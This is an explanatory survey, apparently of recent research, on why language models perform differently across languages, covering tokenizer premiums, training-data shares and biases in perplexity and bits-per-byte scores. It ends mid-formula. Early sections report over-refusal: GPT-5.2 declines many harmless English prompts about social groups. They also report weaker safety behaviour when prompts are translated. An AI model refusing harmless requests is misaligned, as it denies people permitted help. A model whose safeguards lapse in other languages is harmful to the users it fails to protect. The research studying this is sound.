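# Why language models behave differently in different languages: tokenizers, training data, safety tuning and sampling settings as confounds

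## What is compared when a model is tested in two languages

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and people write to them in many languages. The models behave differently across languages. A model may answer a question correctly in English but get it wrong in Swahili, or carry out a request in Swahili that it declines in English. Researchers measure these gaps by giving a model the same material in two languages. Finding the cause of a gap is much harder than measuring it, because many other things change along with the language.

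In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) wrote 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, on patterns such as "A [group] tends to...", and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash complete them in English and Swahili. The prompts contained no harmful requests. GPT-5.2 declined 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. When the group was "Black person", it declined almost 18% of the English prompts. Gemini declined none in either language.

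More than the language differed between the English and Swahili tests. Zhang and colleagues switched off the randomness in the models' answers "to isolate language as the experimental variable", but that removes only chance differences. The Swahili prompts came from Google Translate, and native speakers found errors in them, including a made-up word for "Sikh". GPT-5.2's tokenizer split the Swahili into more and smaller pieces. The model was almost certainly trained on far less Swahili than English, and perhaps on no Swahili examples of what to decline. The program that scored the answers was also weaker in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues hold that the refusal gap, at least, has nothing to do with translation quality. That is likely for a phrase as plain as "Black person", though they did not repeat the test with prompts written by Swahili speakers. Gemini was tested in the same two languages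 and showed no gap, which counts against any explanation based on the languages alone.

### From the prompt to the answer

Before a model can process a sentence, a **tokenizer** cuts it into **tokens**, which may be words, parts of words or a few bytes each. (A byte is a unit of computer storage; a plain English letter takes one.) Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, run it on the words "she shakes shoes". First *s* and *h* merge, then the space joins *sh*, then *e* and *s* merge. With enough text, the merges build up whole words if those words are frequent in the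 sample, and the samples are mostly English.

Tokenizers tend to keep English words whole. The *LLM literacy series*, a set of teaching pages from the University of New Mexico, shows GPT-4's tokenizer splitting "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." into 13 tokens, one for each of the eleven words and two punctuation marks. By contrast, *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) reports that a newer OpenAI tokenizer splits the single Polish word *ustanawiamy* ("we establish") into four tokens, *ustan|aw|iam|y*.

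Comparing whole languages requires **parallel text**, the same content in several languages, aligned sentence by sentence. The **token premium** is the number of tokens in the translation divided by the number in the original, usually English. It depends on both the language and the tokenizer. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted tokens in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that the premium for Swahili was 1.42 on o200k, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and 1.97 on the tokenizer of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In the news translations that Serval (2026) used in *The Invisible Language Tax*, Chinese needs 5% fewer tokens than English on DeepSeek's tokenizer but 40% more on the tokenizer of the French company Mistral.

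Not all papers compute the "premium" the same way. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides tokens per word in one language by tokens per word in English, which ignores that a translation may have more or fewer words. This gives 1.35 for Hausa on o200k, while Câmara's ratio of total token counts gives 2.15. The two figures also come from different texts, but a language that spreads its meaning over many short words will have a low premium per word and still need more tokens per document.

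Token counts can affect experiments in small ways. In the Swahili comparison, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were told to keep completions under 30 tokens. If Swahili takes 1.42 times as many tokens as English to express the same content, 30 tokens of Swahili hold about as much as 21 tokens of English, so a model that followed the instruction literally could say less in Swahili.

Once the tokenizer is settled, the developer starts **pretraining**. The model predicts the next token over an enormous amount of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. These weights include a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A developer who later wants a different tokenizer has to train those lists again, so people who build on somebody else's model usually keep its tokenizer.

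A language's **pretraining share** is its fraction of this text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, is about 42.6% English and 0.01% Swahili, according to figures cited by Zhang and colleagues. Swahili has over 100 million speakers, but by these figures it is a **low-resource language**, one with little text available for training. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can say what text they finally used. A share is also hard to interpret without its unit. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) points out that an Arabic letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character three in UTF-8, the standard encoding. Equal numbers of bytes therefore need not carry equal content. The **byte premium**, the counterpart of the token premium, is the number of bytes a text needs divided by the number its translation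 needs. Two pretraining runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the text, also produce slightly different models. In any comparison, a gap smaller than this **seed variation** may be due to chance.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. **Fine-tuning**, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, teaches it to do so. Câmara reads earlier research as showing that fine-tuning changes style and format with remarkably little data but is a poor way to add knowledge, so gaps in a model's knowledge about or in a language mostly date from pretraining. **Safety tuning** is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Its success is measured by the **refusal rate**, the share of requests that the model explicitly declines. When the requests are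 harmless, as in the Swahili comparison, a refusal counts as **over-refusal**. **Safety-tuning coverage** describes which languages the safety examples are in and how many there are in each. Thin coverage may leave a model answering harmful requests in Swahili, but it may also spare Swahili speakers the mistaken refusals that English speakers get.

When someone sends a prompt, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. **Greedy decoding**, or temperature 0, always picks the most likely token. Otherwise the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The **temperature** setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities, and **nucleus sampling (top-p)** restricts the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at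 least p. If an answer needs more tokens in one language than in another, it goes through more draws, so the same settings may affect the two languages differently.

The result also depends on the software around the model and on how the answers are scored. Commercial products add filters and a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's text. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), translating only the system prompt and the tool descriptions made four commercial models fetch web pages for harmful requests more often. Zhang and colleagues scored answers with another language model, whose accuracy on a separate set of posts about stress was 90% in English but 82% in machine-translated Swahili. Some answers cannot be scored as either refusals or harmful answers. In *SomaliBench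 Eval* (2026), three of the four models produced mostly off-topic, incoherent or wrong-language output in the Somali tests.

### Three meanings of "the effect of language"

If a test finds that a model does worse in Swahili, "the effect of language" could mean any of three things.

The first is the **user gap**, the difference in what a person gets from a product, as it stands, when they write in another language. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, measured it by having nine models play dialogue games such as Taboo and Wordle in 30 languages. The median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. For Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much as in English and reached 58% of its English score. They ran each language only once, with random sampling, so small differences between neighbouring languages are not meaningful,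 but the Irish gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. Someone choosing a chatbot for Irish speakers needs these figures but doesn't need to know what causes the gap.

The **equalised gap** is the difference that would remain if the tokenizer treated both languages equally well, the training data held equal amounts of each, and the sampling settings worked the same way in both. No product meets these conditions, so researchers have to build models that come close. They also have to decide what counts as "equal". Models are worse at predicting text in languages that pack a lot of grammar into single words, such as Finnish or Turkish. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) found that this difference disappeared when the training data was scaled by byte premium, so the earlier "equal" datasets had not been equal in content.

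**Learning difficulty** concerns whether some languages are harder for every kind of model to learn. A gap that remains after conditions are equalised would be evidence for this but would not settle it, because the cause could still be the kind of model. To support a claim about all learners, the gap would have to reappear with other architectures, tokenizers and collections of text. *Anything Goes?* (2025) partly addresses this by giving each language its own small model and tokenizer, then comparing the models on parallel text. This design assumes that a tokenizer with enough sample text will be equally good in every language. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) treats the question as open. In their survey of the research, Shani and colleagues lean towards no, because gaps often shrink as comparisons get fairer and because children everywhere learn the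 language around them, with no general ranking of hard and easy languages.

These meanings are easy to confuse. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that Irish and Maltese are "not intrinsically harder, only under-served", because commercial models do well in them (GPT-5.4 scores 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English). The scores show that a model can do well in Maltese, but not that Maltese took no more effort to learn than English, since only OpenAI knows how much Maltese text or extra work went into the model.

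### Confounds, and steps in a causal chain

A **confound** is something that differs along with language and could produce the observed gap. Researchers usually deal with confounds through an **ablation**, an experiment that changes or removes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. To study the token premium of French, Serval trained a series of tokenizers with the same procedure, vocabulary size and volume of text, varying only the shares of French and English in that text. The premium fell from about 1.8 with no French to 1.17 with a quarter French, and to about 0.75 with the most French-heavy sample, at which point English needed more tokens than French.

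Token count is a confound for the equalised gap and for learning difficulty. It reflects what an engineer put into the tokenizer's sample text, and a comparison that doesn't correct for it attributes the effect of that decision to the language. But token count is part of the user gap, because providers bill by the token and limit how many tokens a model can take in at once. By Serval's figures, a limit of 128,000 tokens holds only as much text in French as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens would hold in English. Correcting the user gap for token count would remove effects that users experience.

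In the user's case, the choice of language changes the number of tokens, which in turn changes the cost and perhaps the quality. Statisticians call an intermediate step like token count a mediator. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) gives the example of strength training, which improves an athlete's performance both directly and indirectly, through the muscle relaxation that follows it. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) applies this split to language models, separating the direct effect of fine-tuning on a task from the indirect effect of making a model mix languages as it reasons.

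The same arithmetic fits a gap between languages. Write $p(\text{language}, \text{cut})$ for a model's accuracy in a language when the tokenizer cuts the text coarsely or finely. English normally gets the coarse cut and Swahili the fine one, so

$$\underbrace{p(\text{sw},\text{fine})-p(\text{en},\text{coarse})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{p(\text{sw},\text{coarse})-p(\text{en},\text{coarse})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{p(\text{sw},\text{fine})-p(\text{sw},\text{coarse})}_{\text{through the tokenizer}}$$

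In a hypothetical case, a model's accuracy is 80% in English and 60% in Swahili, and would be 72% in Swahili if the tokenizer split the text into fewer, longer tokens. The tokenizer then accounts for 12 of the 20 points, though the user is affected by the full gap. The other 8 points can't yet be attributed to the language itself, because they still include the effects of scarce Swahili training text and all other differences. Testing the finished model can't produce the 72% figure, because the model has only learned from Swahili split into many short tokens.

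A gap can affect users even when only one language is involved. *The Script Tax* (2026) compares two ways of spelling identical content in one language. The tokenizer split one spelling into about 3.4 times as many tokens as the other, and the model ran 16.5 times slower on it. People who use that spelling wait longer, but the difference can't be attributed to the language, which is the same in both cases.

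### What each kind of evidence can change

Only an experimenter who trains models can set the causes directly. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does this with 54 tokenizers, and also shows how hard it is to change just one thing. Leaving a language out of a tokenizer's sample text makes that language's tokens shorter. Because each training run uses a fixed number of tokens, the model then usually sees less text in that language too, which mixes the effect of the tokenizer with an effect of the data. Fine-tuning experiments are cheaper and can change which languages the safety examples are in, but they keep the tokenizer and pretraining of the model they start from.

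Researchers testing a released model can change only the prompt, its surroundings and, where the provider allows it, the sampling settings. *SomaliBench Eval* describes the prompt's language as its "only manipulated variable". The experimenters did change only the language, but training had already fixed how each language is tokenized, its share of the data and how much safety tuning it received. Experiments can still locate a gap more exactly by varying the language of each part of the test separately, as Nawal and colleagues do with the request, the web page the model reads and the answer. Repeating a prompt many times at several sampling settings shows whether a gap could be due to chance or to the choice of settings. Comparing one released model with another adds confounds. *TokSuite* (2025), which measures how the choice of tokenizer affects a model's behaviour, lists undisclosed training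 data, architecture, size and length of training among them.

To analyse the metrics, researchers keep the model and its predictions the same and check whether the score itself favours a language, for instance because it is divided by the number of tokens.

Correlations across released models are weaker evidence than they look. In *The Token Tax* (2025), accuracy falls as tokens per word rise in all 50 regressions, one for each combination of ten models and five school subjects. But languages with little training text are also split into more tokens per word, so all 50 regressions share the same confound, and their agreement does not remove it.

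One way to estimate a tokenizer's effect without training a new model is to compare strings that only just made it into the vocabulary with similar strings that only just missed the size limit. Using this comparison, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that a model gives a string significantly more probability when it is a single token than when the tokenizer splits it. Most of the experiments used fairly small models of English, so tokenization can change a model's predictions even within one language.

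## Why scores per token, character or byte favour some languages

The most direct test of how well a model has learned a language is to measure how much probability it assigns to each next token in real text. Researchers usually report the result as an average per token, character or byte. But the same content takes different numbers of tokens, characters and bytes in different languages, so a model can predict two translations equally well and still get very different averages.

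### How much token counts differ

The same text can need many more tokens in one language than in another. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) counted tokens in FLORES-200, about 2,000 sentences that human translators put into 200 languages. On the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used at the time, Italian needed 1.6 times as many tokens as English, Arabic 3 times as many, and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15 times as many. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, stores the word as a consonant and three marks, and the tokenizer split each of these four characters into two or three tokens.

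That figure is now history, because OpenAI has replaced the tokenizer. Churchill and Skiena got a premium of 15.3 for Shan on the old one and 8.1 on its successor, o200k. The most recent counts come from Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, who ran the FLORES-200 sentences in the languages of India through nine tokenizers. These are some of their token premiums:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (o200k) | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Sarvam-30B |
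|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

Most of the gap for Hindi has gone. Santali, which has its own script, does slightly worse on o200k than on the tokenizer it replaced. Nothing about Santali forces a premium of 13, since the Indian company Sarvam AI keeps it to 1.81. An unusual script is not the only cause either, because Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still needs about twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer. Outside India, Serval found that Khmer needs 3.2 times as many tokens as English on o200k, 2.4 times on the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 and 14.3 times on Mistral's. The median of 124 translations needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many, depending on the tokenizer. (Both Serval and Arimbur's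 group have built rival tokenizers, but anyone with the public files can repeat these counts.)

A premium is a ratio to the English token count, so a tokenizer can have a low one because it encodes English inefficiently. Sarvam-1, an earlier tokenizer from Sarvam AI, has a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi, but it also uses 17% more tokens than o200k for the same English. Measured against o200k's English count, its Marathi premium is 1.25. The tokenizer of Anthropic's recent Claude models has an ordinary French premium of 1.45, but it splits all text into small pieces. In Serval's test, it used 84,000 tokens for an English text that the other tokenizers encoded in 52,000 to 54,000.

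A very low premium may be an error. Churchill and Skiena report that T5, a Google model from 2019, needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, and suggest that its vocabulary included many Chinese characters. But their breakdown of that vocabulary shows only ten three-byte characters, the kind Chinese uses. More likely, T5 replaced whole stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token. Petrov and colleagues gave no Chinese figure for a T5-based model because they excluded every language in which more than 10% of characters came out as unknown.

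Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, tested whether premiums come only from English-heavy tokenizer training text. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language, with the same amount of text and matched vocabulary sizes. Token counts for parallel text still varied widely. For seven of the languages with the highest counts, they also trained tokenizers on translations of the same content, but this barely helped. One cause they identified is that most tokenizers don't let a token cross a space, so a language written with many short words needs at least one token for each. Gaps narrowed when they dropped this rule, and also when they chose a separate vocabulary size for each language.

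A multilingual tokenizer has a fixed number of vocabulary slots, so giving more to one language leaves fewer for the others. In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026), Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam tried to use fewer tokens than o200k with a vocabulary of the same size. One version did so in 160 of 204 languages. They then tripled the sample text for the 44 languages where it was behind. The new version moved ahead of o200k in 33 languages but lost its lead in eight others, including Greek, Korean and Polish. Token counts are therefore likely to remain unequal even when developers try to be fair.

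### Characters and bytes

Character and byte counts do not depend on the tokenizer, but they do depend on the writing system, so they are not neutral units. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) explains that in UTF-8, Hindi, Thai and Chinese characters take three bytes each, while a plain English letter takes one.

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, split the byte premium of a language $L$ into parts:

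$$\frac{\text{bytes}_L}{\text{bytes}_{en}} = \frac{\text{bytes}_L}{\text{characters}_L}\times\frac{\text{characters}_L}{\text{characters}_{en}}\times\frac{\text{characters}_{en}}{\text{bytes}_{en}}$$

The last factor is close to 1, so the premium is roughly the number of bytes per character times the relative length of the text in characters. These can pull in opposite directions, as Petrov and colleagues' counts on FLORES-200 show:

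| Language | Characters relative to English | Bytes relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 0.88 | 1.60 |
| Italian | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Burmese | 1.24 | 3.51 |
| Shan | 1.42 | 3.94 |

A Chinese character takes three bytes, but Chinese needs only a third as many characters as English, so the same content takes nearly the same number of bytes in both languages. Burmese needs more characters than English and more bytes for each. On a different collection of parallel text, Arnett and colleagues put the Burmese byte premium, the number of bytes it needs relative to English for the same content, at 5.10, so the exact figure also depends on the text compared. They put the Georgian premium at 4.34, which means a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

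Much of the extra length is redundant. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the texts with gzip, a byte premium of 4.0 fell to about 1.7. For example, every letter of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, starts with the same byte in UTF-8, and the second byte has only two possible values, so most of the information is in the third. A model that has seen some Hindi can predict the first two bytes very easily, so they make the text longer but hardly any harder to predict.

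### One prediction, four scores

The **surprisal** of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one that the model was sure of has none. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the total is

$$S=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

If the text has $c$ characters and $b$ bytes, the usual scores are

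$$\text{perplexity}=2^{S/n}\qquad \text{bits per character}=\frac{S}{c}\qquad \text{bits per byte}=\frac{S}{b}$$

**Sentence-level surprisal** is just $S$, which researchers add up or average over the same set of parallel sentences in each language. Lower is better for all four. A **perplexity** of 32 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 32 equally likely tokens. (Many papers use natural logarithms and call the result "negative log-likelihood". One of their units is 1.44 bits.)

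In an invented example, a model predicts the English and Hindi versions of a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 60 bits for each. The English version has 60 characters of one byte each. The Hindi version has 48 letters and vowel signs of three bytes each, plus six one-byte spaces.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level surprisal | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Tokens | 12 | 30 |
| Characters | 60 | 54 |
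| Bytes | 60 | 150 |
| Perplexity | 32 | 4 |
| Bits per character | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Bits per byte | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The model scores far better on Hindi than on English by perplexity or bits per byte, but slightly worse by bits per character. If a Chinese translation also took 60 bits and had 20 characters of three bytes each, it would tie with English on bits per byte but score 3.0 bits per character, three times as bad as English.

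The size of the distortion follows from the premiums:

$$\frac{\text{bits per byte}_L}{\text{bits per byte}_{en}}=\frac{S_L/S_{en}}{\text{byte premium}_L}$$

Hindi has a byte premium of 2.5 in the example. The model could therefore need 150 bits for the Hindi sentence, 2.5 times as many as for the English one, and still score 1.0 bits per byte in both languages. The logarithm of perplexity follows the same formula, with the token premium in place of the byte premium.

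Bits per byte also depends on how the text is encoded. Kim and Jung propose an encoding that keeps one-byte characters as they are and stores three-byte characters in two bytes. It would shrink the Hindi sentence from 150 bytes to 102 and raise its score from 0.4 to 0.59 bits per byte, even though the sentence and the model's predictions would be the same.

Each of these averages can be used to compare models within one language. If two models are scored on the same English text, the number of bytes is the same for both, so bits per byte compares them fairly even if their tokenizers differ. Perplexity requires the same text and the same tokenizer. Some less common scores avoid the problem between languages by starting from the total surprisal of the text. "Bits per English character" divides each language's total by the length of the English version, and "information parity" divides the English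 total by the other language's. Both rank languages in the same order as sentence-level surprisal, because the English length and total are the same for every language compared.

### A test on fifty small models

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English in 2019, shows this distortion. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), by researchers from Georgetown University and EleutherAI, reports its results on FLORES-200 in four languages. Its perplexity was 50 in English and 9 in Russian, and since lower perplexity is better, Russian would seem to be by far its better language. But when it had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, it was right 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian, where guessing would give 50%. Its average surprisal per sentence, in natural-log units, was 99 in English and 249 in Russian. Dividing these totals by the surprisal per token gives about 25 tokens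 for an English sentence and 110 for a Russian one. GPT-2's tokenizer had cut the Russian into fragments of letters, many of which were easy to guess from the ones before.

To study the scores without the complications of a released model, the same researchers used 50 small models of the GPT-2 type. There were five for each of ten languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish), with vocabularies from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. Each model had learned from its language's version of the same 2.3 million sentences, mostly film and television subtitles.

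The team then checked whether each score followed the length of the text. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. A negative value here means that languages with longer texts get better scores.

| Score | Unit of length | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 | below 0.001 |
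| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 | below 0.001 |
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 | 0.008 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | characters | −0.38 | 0.28 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | tokens | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | bytes | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The number of bytes in a language's translation is nearly enough to predict its rank on bits per byte. Chinese, with the shortest texts, came last on both bits per byte and bits per character. The models' ranking on perplexity mostly followed vocabulary size, with the smallest vocabularies at the top whatever the language, because a small vocabulary splits text into more pieces, each easier to predict. These findings count against Shani and colleagues' recommendation to use characters or bytes as fairer units.

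The evidence that sentence-level surprisal is free of such bias is much weaker than the evidence that the other scores are biased. The correlations with characters and bytes are based on ten language averages. With ten points, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.65 to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the 95% interval around −0.38 runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.3. The data are compatible with no bias, but also with a bias about as strong as that of bits per character. *Apples to Apples?* argues that the sample was large enough because it revealed the biases of the other scores. But the correlations for those scores were close to −0.9, and a sample large enough to detect a very strong effect can easily miss a moderate one. The correlation with tokens uses all 50 models, but there are five for each language, so they are not 50 independent observations.

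The better argument for using the total score is that it avoids dividing by length, which would make the score depend on length. A tokenizer can still affect the total by making the model learn better or worse, but that is a real difference in prediction, and measuring it requires training models with different tokenizers.

The ranking of languages by sentence-level surprisal also changed more between test sets than the rankings by the other scores. The researchers consider this a strength because total surprisal responds to the text's content, while the other scores mostly reflect its length. Some of the change could also be due to chance. The experiment had only one model for each language and vocabulary size, so it can't show how much the results vary between random seeds.

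The same biases appeared in six larger models of English, Chinese and Arabic, trained on about 20 times as much text. The team also tested nine released multilingual models on four languages. The most informative was BLOOM, an open model from 2022 whose developers published the make-up of its training data. *Apples to Apples?* lists the shares as 31% English, 18% Chinese, less than 1% Arabic and no Russian. Russian nevertheless ranked first by perplexity, and Chinese ranked last by both bits per byte and bits per character. Only sentence-level surprisal ranked the four languages in order of their share of the training data. This check assumes that a model predicts a language better when it has been trained on more of it, which is reasonable when the shares differ as much as 31% and zero. For models with undisclosed training data, such as Llama and Qwen, the team could check only whether the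 main training language ranked first.

### Do translations carry equal information?

Comparing languages by sentence-level surprisal is fair only if the translations give the model the same amount to predict. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) argue in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* that parallel text does not guarantee this. Translators keep the meaning the same, but surprisal measures how predictable a particular wording is, and one meaning can be worded in many ways. If the scores tracked meaning, two paraphrases in the same language should score about the same. At the very least, the choice of paraphrase should not change which of two languages scores better.

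They tested this on 1,997 English news sentences, each with four German versions. Two were independent translations, and the other two were rewordings of those translations that departed from the original phrasing as much as possible. The models were small ones that Poelman and de Lhoneux had trained on European Parliament proceedings. With separate English and German models, the English score fell between the lowest and highest German scores for 47% of the sentences, so which language looked easier for those sentences depended on the German wording.

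Averages over the whole set were steadier. The four German versions averaged between 6.43 and 6.64, all below the English 6.91. Poelman and de Lhoneux then sorted the German versions of each sentence from most to least predictable and made four new sets. The averages now ran from 5.89 to 7.23, with English in between. German would therefore appear easier to model than English to a researcher who happened to use the most predictable set, but harder with the least predictable set.

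Their "negative log-likelihood" in this test is an average per token. The other scores were bits per character and a measure based on how highly the model ranked the correct token, so they never tested the paraphrases on sentence totals. Their argument still applies to totals, which also depend on wording. In another of their experiments, on models trained on United Nations documents, French did worst on the scores calculated from totals, even though its score per token was sometimes better than that of English. They attribute this to long French translations. Serval likewise found that French news translations have 18% more characters than the English originals. A high French total might mean that the model is worse at French, or that French translators write more.

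*Apples to Apples?* replies that paraphrases differ slightly in meaning, so there is no reason to expect equal surprisal. "Can you play chess?" may be a question about whether a board is available, while "Do you know how to play chess?" is only about knowing the rules. Translators are under more pressure than paraphrasers to stay close to the original. The researchers therefore repeated the German test without the rewordings. They used the two independent translations, a set with the more predictable translation of each sentence, and a set with the less predictable one. English had the lower sentence-level surprisal in every comparison, but the order by perplexity changed with the translation, especially for models with larger vocabularies. The order by sentence-level surprisal was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and became stable at around 500.

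This deals with much of the practical worry, because people who build test sets use what a translator wrote and do not pick the most predictable of four versions of each sentence. Without such selection, all four German versions, including the rewordings, fall on the same side of English in Poelman and de Lhoneux's averages.

However, the repeat was an easier test than the original, because the lowest score from two careful translations will usually be less extreme than the lowest from four versions, two of them deliberately unusual. *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that the most predictable German set might score below English if paraphrases were included. The repeat also covers only one pair of languages, with English always the source. A stable order does not prove that a score is fair. Bits per byte and bits per character were just as stable across the German translations, but the same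 paper shows that both depend heavily on text length.

Averaging over 500 sentences cancels out one translator's odd choices, but not a habit shared by all translators into a language, such as spelling out what the English leaves implicit. This may be why the French translations are long.

The chess example also shows a difficulty with translations, which limit the possible wordings but still allow more than one. Poelman and de Lhoneux pair the two English questions with a single Spanish one, *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*, which either could translate. If the English questions carry different amounts of information, they cannot both carry the same amount as the Spanish.

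Sentence-level surprisal is the best of these scores for comparing languages, because its remaining errors come from the texts rather than from an arbitrary unit. But a gap between two languages means little unless it is clearly larger than the gap between two translations into the same language. In Poelman and de Lhoneux's per-token averages, the closest German version was 0.27 below English, and the German versions differed from each other by up to 0.21. Even a clear gap doesn't show whether the model learned one language less well or whether that language is harder to model. Separating these explanations requires experiments that control the training data.

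Accuracy on a test avoids the problem of units because it doesn't depend on the length of the text, but comparing it across languages requires questions that are equally hard in each. *Apples to Apples?* points out that equal marks on exams written separately for Indonesia and Turkey do not show equal ability, because nobody matched the exams' difficulty. Grammar tests can be even less comparable. MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, has 4,615 items for Old Russian and seven for Gujarati. Such a test would be trivial in Chinese, because Chinese verbs don't change to match their subjects.

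## Training runs in which only the tokenizer changes

A language that needs more tokens takes more computation to process, but that alone doesn't mean a model learns it less well. To test how the tokenizer affects learning, researchers train sets of models that differ only in their tokenizer and test them on the same text. The results confirm that the tokenizer affects what a model learns. However, giving a low-resource language more of the vocabulary may not help. In the largest of these experiments, it made the models worse at that language.

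### How languages compete for vocabulary

At each step, byte-pair encoding adds the pair that occurs most often across all the languages in the sample. Suppose a sample holds 1,000 megabytes of English and 2 of Tamil, and the last pair added before the vocabulary is full occurs 1,000 times. An English pair then needs to occur only once per megabyte of English to be added, while a Tamil pair needs to occur 500 times per megabyte of Tamil. As a result, the vocabulary includes fairly rare English words but only the most common Tamil fragments. Tamil letters also take three bytes each, so if the tokenizer starts from bytes, the first Tamil merges only form single letters.

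A developer can add Tamil to the sample, but the tokenizer will then handle the other languages less well. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) gives a small example. GPT-SW3 is a family of models for the Nordic languages, and its tokenizer also handles English and computer code. This shared tokenizer split text in every language into more pieces than a tokenizer trained on that language alone. Icelandic and code were the least represented in the shared vocabulary.

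### How the vocabulary can affect learning

The simplest effect is on the amount of text, since a fixed number of training tokens holds less text in a language that the tokenizer splits heavily. If the developer samples documents at fixed rates across languages, the heavily split documents use up the tokens faster, so the model trains on less text in every language.

The vocabulary also determines how often each token appears in training, and the model learns about a token only from the places where it occurs. *TokSuite* gives the example of "dogs". If the tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about each part. Using a single token for "dogs" shortens the tokenized text, but the model has to learn that token from its own, rarer occurrences. This might matter when there is very little training text, but it hardly matters when there is plenty.

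Splitting a word also turns one prediction into several. This can change a real model's results, although a perfect model would give the word the same probability either way, because a word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Some of these effects can help while others hurt, so we can't tell by reasoning alone which tokenizer is best for a language.

Multilingual BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words in 104 languages, often did worse than similar models built for a single language. The single-language models had tokenizers that fitted their language better, but some had also trained on far more text in that language, over 40 times as much for Turkish. To separate the two effects, Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, trained new single-language models on equal amounts of text, some with the language's own tokenizer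 and some with the multilingual one. Models with the language's own tokenizer did better in 38 of 48 comparisons, and the researchers concluded that the tokenizer mattered about as much as the amount of data. In languages that its vocabulary already covered well, the multilingual model did almost as well as the single-language models.

### The effect of one vocabulary entry

Whole tokenizers differ in many ways at once. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, by Pietro Lesci and colleagues, focuses on a single vocabulary entry and estimates how much being one token raises the probability a model gives a string. Comparing strings inside the vocabulary with strings outside it would be misleading, because those inside are more frequent.

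Lesci and colleagues got around this with regression discontinuity, a method that social scientists use when a rule has a sharp threshold. To learn what a scholarship does for students, for example, one can compare those who scored just above the required mark with those who scored just below it. Here the threshold is the vocabulary's size limit, $K$. If byte-pair encoding keeps running past $K$, it reveals which strings would have come next. With a limit of 32,000, strings number 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally frequent, but only the first is a token. For a string of rank $r$, the method fits

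$$\text{average log-probability} = f(r) + \psi\cdot[\,r\le K\,]$$

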